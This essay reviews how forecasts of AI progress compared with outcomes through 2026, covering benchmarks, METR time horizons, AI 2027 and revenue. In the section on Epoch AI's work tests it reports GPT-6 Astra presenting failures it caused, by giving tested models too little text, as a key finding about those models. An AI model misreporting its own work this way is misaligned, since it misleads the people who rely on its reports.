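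In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) defends a weaker version of the paradox, in which how hard a task is for people at best weakly predicts how hard it is for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining the cats in a photograph until the 2010s. In March 2025 Erdil used the paradox to predict that AI would reach human level first on tasks where it has more data than people do and where evolution has given people no especially efficient method. He argued, eighteen months before AI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, that scientific reasoning is more exposed to automation than economists had assumed, because people did not evolve to do it efficiently.

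Most AI researchers had expected roughly the opposite. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name one of the last occupations that machines would be able to take over. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Some respondents may have named their own job, since AI researchers belong in the first category. Still, these answers are close to what someone would give if they assumed that whatever is hard for people must be hard for AI.

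The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, objects that nobody has tested the paradox. A fair test would take a broad sample of tasks and compare their difficulty for people and for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, and others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find neither kind interesting, so they talk about tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, which makes the two kinds of difficulty look opposed. *Moravec’s Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, a forum essay, similarly argues that the two are poorly correlated rather than opposed, and that people remember the striking mismatches.

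Narayanan's best counterexample is vision, which people cited as proof of Moravec's paradox until object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. That improvement used ideas that researchers had mostly worked out before Moravec's book appeared. The 2016 survey also gives mixed evidence. The paradox holds for theorems and laundry, but transcribing speech in a noisy room, which is clearly a perception task, came early, as did running on two legs.

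Even if the paradox were exactly right, it wouldn't explain the surprise, because AI researchers already knew about it. Narayanan complains that they repeat it endlessly. Yet the researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted that AI would do laundry in the early 2020s and prove publishable theorems in the 2060s, so they don't seem to have used the paradox in their forecasts.

### Ignorance and investment

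Some errors come from the forecaster rather than the task. Ignorance of recent work explains some of the 2022 survey's errors but not the LEAP panel's, and reading more would not have revealed DeepMind's secret win over a Go professional in 2015.

Forecasting skill doesn't solve the problem either, though it helps. Alexander describes a comparison of Metaculus forecasts with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before:

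probability = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

where s is the number of times the event has happened in n opportunities. Across 1,373 yes-or-no questions, Metaculus forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points. On the 56 questions about AI they beat it by 0.88, about 70% as much. Alexander warns that Metaculus may simply have asked harder questions about AI.

Forecasters also underestimated how much companies would spend. According to Planned Obsolescence, XPT participants predicted in 2022 that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost $100–180 million. Stanford's AI Index later estimated that Google spent about $191 million on computing to train Gemini Ultra, which it announced in December 2023. If that estimate is right, spending passed the top of the range about seven years early. A reader of the article who looked up the details found that the experts started with much higher figures and lowered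 them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by less. The discussion apparently made the experts' forecast on this question worse.

In 2023, Ajeya Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she expected the largest training run to cost more than $1 billion by 2025. That forecast is hard to score because laboratories rarely publish the cost of a single run, though their total spending is easier to find. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But that total includes experiments and the cost of serving customers, so it can grow much faster than the cost of the largest run.

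Revenue forecasts were too low as well. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may turn out too high.

How much of the surprise about AI's abilities came from these errors about money is less clear. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI would have improved over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have mattered most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have mattered least, but they thought all five were important. (Suspiciously many answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some had misunderstood the question.)

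Greater investment could explain why progress in Go surprised forecasters, since DeepMind used far more people and processors than earlier teams. But Minerva's record came more from mathematical training and voting among its answers than from the model's size. Self-driving cars disappointed the people funding them despite billions of dollars of investment.

### Straight lines and log-odds

Todd blames part of his own error on thinking in percentage points instead of log-odds. A simple model shows why log-odds might be the better scale. Suppose that a system's skill s rises steadily and that all the problems have the same difficulty d. If the chance of solving a problem is

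p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − d))

then ln(p / (1 − p)) = s − d, so the log-odds rise in a straight line. The score itself follows an S-shaped curve. It barely moves at first, climbs quickly through the middle, and slows down near 100%. Someone who draws a straight line through the early part will forecast too little progress.

FrontierMath seems to be a good example of a benchmark where extrapolating log-odds predicts progress better than extrapolating raw scores. The record rose from 2% at the start of 2025 to 40.7% a year later. Extending that rise in a straight line for another nine months adds 29 points and gives 70% for September 2026. In log-odds, the record rose by 3.52, from −3.89 to −0.38. Adding three-quarters of that gain for the same nine months gives 2.26, or a score of 91%. The actual record in September was 94%.

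However, the agreement depends on the starting point. OpenAI announced o3's score of 24% just before the new year. A log-odds line from 24% to 40.7% reaches only 55% nine months later, about the same as a straight line's 53%. Both baselines are defensible, and the method doesn't determine which to use.

The test itself was also flawed. Epoch AI announced in *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) that an audit had addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems, and that every model scored higher on the corrected version. The 40.7% comes from the old version and the 94% from the new one. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 123 corrections and 5 removals in Tiers 1–3, which leaves 172 of the original 300 problems (57%) unchanged. If models couldn't get credit for the faulty problems, no model could have scored much more than 57% on the old version, and a forecast of 91% would have been wrong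 however good AI became.

Dividing the old scores by 0.573 gives a rough idea of what they would have been without the faulty problems:

| Starting record | Record at the end of 2025 | Straight-line forecast for September 2026 | Log-odds forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, as published | 40.7% | 70% | 91% |
| 24%, as published | 40.7% | 53% | 55% |
| 3.5% (the 2%, adjusted) | 71% | Over 100% | 98% |
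| 42% (the 24%, adjusted) | 71% | 93% | 86% |

After the adjustment, a straight-line forecast comes closest to 94%, which means the impressive 91% was partly luck. This result doesn't make straight lines a good method, since one of them predicts an impossible score. The adjustment is only approximate, because models may have solved some of the faulty problems anyway.

Forecasters had little reason to suspect any of this. In October 2025 Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate. By then models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. The audit later left almost exactly the same share unchanged, though this may be a coincidence. The errors also make the LEAP forecasts harder to judge. The median expert's forecast of 75% by 2030 looks very cautious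 for the corrected test, but that score might have been unreachable on the test as it stood when the experts answered.

A further worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compared GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI had with its scores on those Epoch AI had held back. In Tiers 1–3, the model scored 52% on the first group and 42% on the second. In Tier 4, it scored 25% on the first and 55% on the second. Neither difference was statistically significant.

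MATH is a harder test of extrapolating in log-odds. The record rose from 6.9% in mid-2021 to 50.3% in mid-2022. Extending that rise for another year gives 94% with a straight line and 93% with log-odds, but the actual record in mid-2023 was 69.6%. One large jump isn't enough to establish a trend on any scale. Neither method would have helped before the jump, when there was no rise to extend.

Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't do at all, he thinks forecasters should instead estimate the difficulty from first principles, starting with the human brain. He estimates that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in the first 30 years of life. Developers already have access to that much computation, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. He gives 10⁴⁵ operations as an upper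 limit on what evolution could have used to find one. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale between what AI developers had used by early 2025 and that limit, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover 3 of the remaining 15 or more factors of ten. That gives at most about a 20% chance of human-level AI by then, which he halves to allow for mistakes in the model.

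These numbers are very rough, and the method is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do a particular task. Its advantage is that a score of zero doesn't count as evidence that success is far away. Erdil points to a 2016 magazine table of what AI could and couldn't do. It didn't mention question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics, so someone who extrapolated from it would have forecast the wrong abilities.

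### Do abilities appear suddenly?

If AI abilities appear without warning, forecasters had little chance of predicting them. In 2022 Wei, then at Google, and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They listed dozens of examples, including arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply.

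Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the sharp rise often comes from the way researchers keep score. Suppose that an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵:

| Digits correct | Whole answers correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
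| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

The first column rises smoothly, while the second seems to jump suddenly. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that many emergent abilities showed gradual improvement when they gave partial credit, or when they used enough test questions to detect very low scores. They also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks only by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

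Small tests hide early progress in the same way. A model with a 3% chance of solving each problem has a 63% chance of solving none out of 15. If its success rate rises from 0.1% to 3%, it will probably score zero both before and after the rise. A further rise from 3% to about 49% will look like a breakthrough, even though it is the same size in log-odds.

Not everyone accepts that emergence is an illusion. Researchers in China reported in 2024 that some abilities stay near chance until a model's error in predicting text falls below a threshold, even when the scoring gives partial credit. All-or-nothing scoring, which can make progress look abrupt, is also the more relevant measure for many purposes. For example, a customer can't use an invoice whose total has only four of five digits right. A smoother measure helps forecasters only if it lets them predict when the all-or-nothing score will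 rise.

On the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose smoothly with model size, and the trend suggested slow progress. The record score then jumped for reasons that had little to do with size.

A single open problem is even harder to forecast, because there is no partial score to follow. The Riemann hypothesis went from unproved to proved, and outsiders could infer very little about November even from the partial result that Claude found in August. A large set of open problems can show gradual progress, since each solution raises the count. Epoch AI published one such set on 1 September 2026, with 68 of Erdős's unsolved problems written in Lean, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget.

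## What the record implies for forecasting AI agents

An AI agent takes many steps with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to finish a task. Forecasts of when agents will be able to do office work lack a partial score to follow, as do forecasts of when AI will prove a particular theorem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to provide one. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

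### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Professionals in software, machine learning and security attempt most of the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate p to the human time t, which can be written as

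p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β)

Here H is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals H, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which p is 0.8.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve would put GPT-5's 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. A forecast that AI agents will complete eight-hour tasks means little unless it gives a success rate.

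A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by an experienced employee. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being even on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

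### Longer horizons, noisier measurements

By early 2026 METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that its expanded task set already had few tasks the latest models couldn't do, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the set nearly saturated. That February, METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

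Analysis choices also matter more when models approach the limit of what a test can measure. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% but affected older models less.

On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so "a week" is a rough figure.

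The speed of improvement is better established than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, because multiplying all the times by the same number shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

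Making a task ten times longer may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that those of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If AI's underlying skill had grown steadily, horizons should have lengthened more slowly after passing half an hour, but their growth did not slow.

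### Forecasts of horizons and computer use

In spring 2026 the LEAP panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, reached 3 hours 6 minutes. Todd dates this result to April, although METR published the measurement on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Mythos exceeded only the public's forecast, but nearly eight months of the year remained.

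Much of the panel's error came from its starting point. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours by December implied a doubling about every seven months, a reasonable pace that matches the long-run trend in the original METR paper. But the record was about to double to 3.1 hours, and the same growth from there would have given a forecast of 7 hours.

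Their longer forecast is harder to defend. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability in 2030. Even starting from 1.5 hours, task length would need to double only every 21 months to reach eight hours in mid-2030. The experts either expected progress to slow sharply after 2026 or didn't compare their two answers.

Computer use also improved faster than forecast. The record on OSWorld, a benchmark of 361 everyday tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, rose from 24.5% when the AI Digest survey opened to 72.6% at the end of 2025. The median forecast was 60%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also scored 72.6%, by coincidence, on OSWorld 2.0, a newer benchmark. Confusing the two benchmarks would make it seem that computer use had not improved for most of 2026.

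METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other fields, including computer use and self-driving. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so forecasters can't use the horizon for software tasks to predict performance in computer use or self-driving.

### AI 2027 at three-quarters speed

The most detailed forecast of agents is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes agents that automate AI research and lead to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. In February 2026, their *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* put progress on the measurable predictions at about 65% of the forecast pace. By July, with more data, their preliminary figure was about 75%.

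The effect on the scenario's dates is simple to work out. The start of 2027 was 1.75 years after publication and the end was 2.75 years after it. Dividing both by the pace gives the new dates:

| Pace | Start of the scenario's 2027 | End of the scenario's 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

This assumes a constant pace. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

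The single percentage also averages over large differences between predictions. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion, while its market value reached $500 billion months late. The result also depends on the weighting. Weighting each prediction equally, instead of each category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% even in February.

The forecasters' grade on time horizons depends on whether they are judged by the forecast they published or the one they intended. Their original graph contained an error, and one reader took from it an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. Actual progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed, but 104% as fast as a central run of the model behind it. The published forecast was therefore too fast, even if the intended one was about right. The forecasters also graded their own work, although they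 published the individual rulings in a spreadsheet.

### A projection for December 2026

Time horizons make projections easy to calculate. If the horizon is h₀ now and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

h = h₀ × 2^(m/d)

If the starting point is 3 hours in April 2026, doubling every seven months gives 3 × 2^(8/7), or about 6.6 hours, by December, eight months later. Doubling every four months gives 3 × 2², or 12 hours.

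| Source | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 | Eight-hour tasks at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP public | 3 hours | 2037 |
| LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| LEAP superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Todd | 6 hours | Not given |
| Doubling every seven months | 6.6 hours | February 2027 |
| Doubling every four months | 12 hours | October 2026 |

Both projections are far ahead of the panel, and the choice of doubling time changes the December figure by a factor of only 1.8. The starting measurement can matter more. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Within weeks METR published its estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her forecast much too conservative. Projecting from 12 hours in February gives 32 hours by December at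 the slower pace and 68 at the faster one. But the top of the confidence interval for METR's estimate is more than 12 times the bottom, a much larger difference than the one between the two paces.

The pace might also change, because agents now help to build their successors. METR examined this with access to internal data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Forecasters can reasonably give some weight to a faster trend, but the evidence doesn't settle the question.

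### Work that an employer would accept

METR can score most of its tasks automatically, but few employers can score their work that way. Epoch AI tested models on its own work, including graphic design and planning research, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leading models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Every one of those results would have had to be revised or rejected, so the score doesn't mean the models could take over 65% of the work.

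A high score can still leave a person with much to do. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, and someone who only skimmed the write-up could have believed it. However, Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and now partly automates that step.

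Newer models did no better by the strictest standard. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The six included the two models with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, so a top score on that index did not guarantee work that Epoch AI would accept from an employee.

The results on tasks that depend on judgement in METR's November update fit this pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff considered none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful. But it also reports that recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and the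 second suggests that judgement is improving too.

The widest gap between benchmark and real-work horizons comes from the technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimated METR's 80% horizon from models' scores on other benchmarks and got 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September. He puts this at 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. METR did not measure the 26.7-hour figure, which is far above the six hours that Todd thought was on track for December.

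Naam discusses the objection that real work also includes requests nobody could fulfil. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon could be very short even if it were excellent at everything feasible. This could shrink the gap considerably but is unlikely to remove it, since OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

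Studies of software development test whether more AI output leads to more finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The developers doubled the number of code changes they proposed, and the share later reversed did not rise. But MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% and software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. A forecast that releases would grow as fast as coding activity would have been far too high.

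### Jobs, usage and revenue

Predictions that agents would take jobs in 2025 were premature. That January, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" during the year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger graded the forecast as failed. AI 2027 did better on this point. It predicted that in mid-2025 personal assistants would struggle to attract widespread use while specialised coding agents began to change programming.

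Forecasters also underestimated how widely people would use AI. Todd reports that most LEAP panellists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

Forecasters missed revenue by more than any of these. Respondents to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting figure, but OpenAI's part of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI's figure for the end of 2024 is about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to that figure, they would have forecast about $22 billion. The old baseline therefore explains roughly half of the error in proportional terms, and underestimated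 growth explains the rest.

Fast-growing revenue is good evidence that people find AI useful, but not that they can leave it unsupervised. Customers may pay for a draft that saves them an hour even if they have to correct it, so the revenue is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that models fail its tasks.

### Which forecasters did best

In his October 2026 review of the previous 18 months, Todd ranks superforecasters and the general public as the most pessimistic about AI progress. AI experts did better but still underestimated its pace. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

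Amodei's six-month forecast about AI-written code barely fits this rule, and only if he meant Anthropic alone. The rule would have failed badly for self-driving cars, where Musk's predicted two years became more than ten.

Todd's ranking is useful but limited, because he chose the questions and did the scoring himself while comparing his own forecasts with other people's. Many of the questions concerned mathematics, programming and revenue, which all grew unusually fast. Anyone inclined to expect rapid progress would have looked skilful over such a period, but might have done badly on questions about household robots. The results also aren't independent, because one generation of better models can settle several questions at once.

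Superforecasters sometimes expect faster progress than experts do, as they did on both of LEAP's time-horizon questions. They may have learned from their earlier mistakes. Among panellists who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026, superforecasters raised their average rating by 0.39 on a ten-level scale and experts by 0.20. A forecaster's recent record on similar questions is therefore probably a better guide than the group they belong to.

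### Forecasting the next agents

Forecasters should predict test scores, reliable work and adoption separately. Suppose the question is whether small firms will use an agent for their bookkeeping within three years. A forecaster might give an 80% chance that an agent passes a good bookkeeping test, a 50% chance that accountants accept its work without redoing it if it passes, and a 40% chance that a tenth of small firms adopt it if accountants accept its work. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 16%. Someone who thinks only about the test could easily answer 80%. Forecasters should also predict revenue separately, since firms may pay for the agent long before they trust it.

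Before estimating growth, a forecaster should establish the current level. Outdated baselines made the forecasts for revenue and time horizons less accurate, and probably did the same to the Cybench forecasts. Checking when the record was set and whether anyone has tested the newest models takes a few minutes, and in a fast-moving field it can matter more than an elaborate model of the trend.

Forecasters should expect AI agents to gain an ability sooner if a program can check the results. Cotra's ten predictions for 2026 are a small test of this, because she made them all on the same day. Planned Obsolescence reports that by August, AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on track in video and logistics. AI systems had achieved perfect scores at that summer's Mathematical Olympiad. She had given an 80% chance that an agent could organise a child's birthday party by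 December. In August she couldn't tell whether one could, but she was sure that none could yet organise a wedding for 100 guests.

Forecasters should also put more probability on very early dates, even if they keep the same median. Raising the chance of an early arrival from 2% to 10% lowers a forecaster's surprisal by 2.3 bits if it happens and raises it by only 0.12 bits if it doesn't. The change therefore lowers average surprisal if such events happen more than about 5% of the time. The superforecasters who gave 2.3% to Olympiad gold by 2025 would have scored better with a higher probability, although one remembered surprise can't establish how often such events occur.

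### The danger of overcorrecting

People who have underestimated AI several times may then overestimate it. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) describes earlier, reasonably compelling arguments that progress in 2025 would be very fast, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Progress had sped up, with the horizon doubling about every 135 days compared with 210 historically, but by much less than those arguments suggested it might.

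Other forecasts predicted too much progress after a period of surprising success. Metaculus forecasters gave a 90% chance that an image model would win Alexander's bet by the end of 2023, but none did. AI 2027 and the AI Digest survey both predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than models achieved. OpenAI's later audit suggests that faulty tests were one reason scores fell short, though Epoch AI had doubted that explanation. AI can keep improving at a task after its benchmark score stops rising.

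Forecasters can also easily correct for the same error more than once. A forecast that starts from the newest horizon already includes the latest surprise. Choosing a shorter doubling time because of that surprise counts part of the same evidence again, and doubling the result to make up for past pessimism counts it a third time. If the horizon was 3 hours in April, the shorter doubling time raises the December projection from 6.6 hours to 12, and doubling the result raises it to 24.

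Cotra found that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but she did not think she should automatically raise her probabilities for the most extreme outcomes. She had chosen her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and being easy to specify also makes a task easier for AI. Even if agents can do well-defined tasks sooner than forecast, they may be later than forecast in handling work whose requirements nobody has written down.
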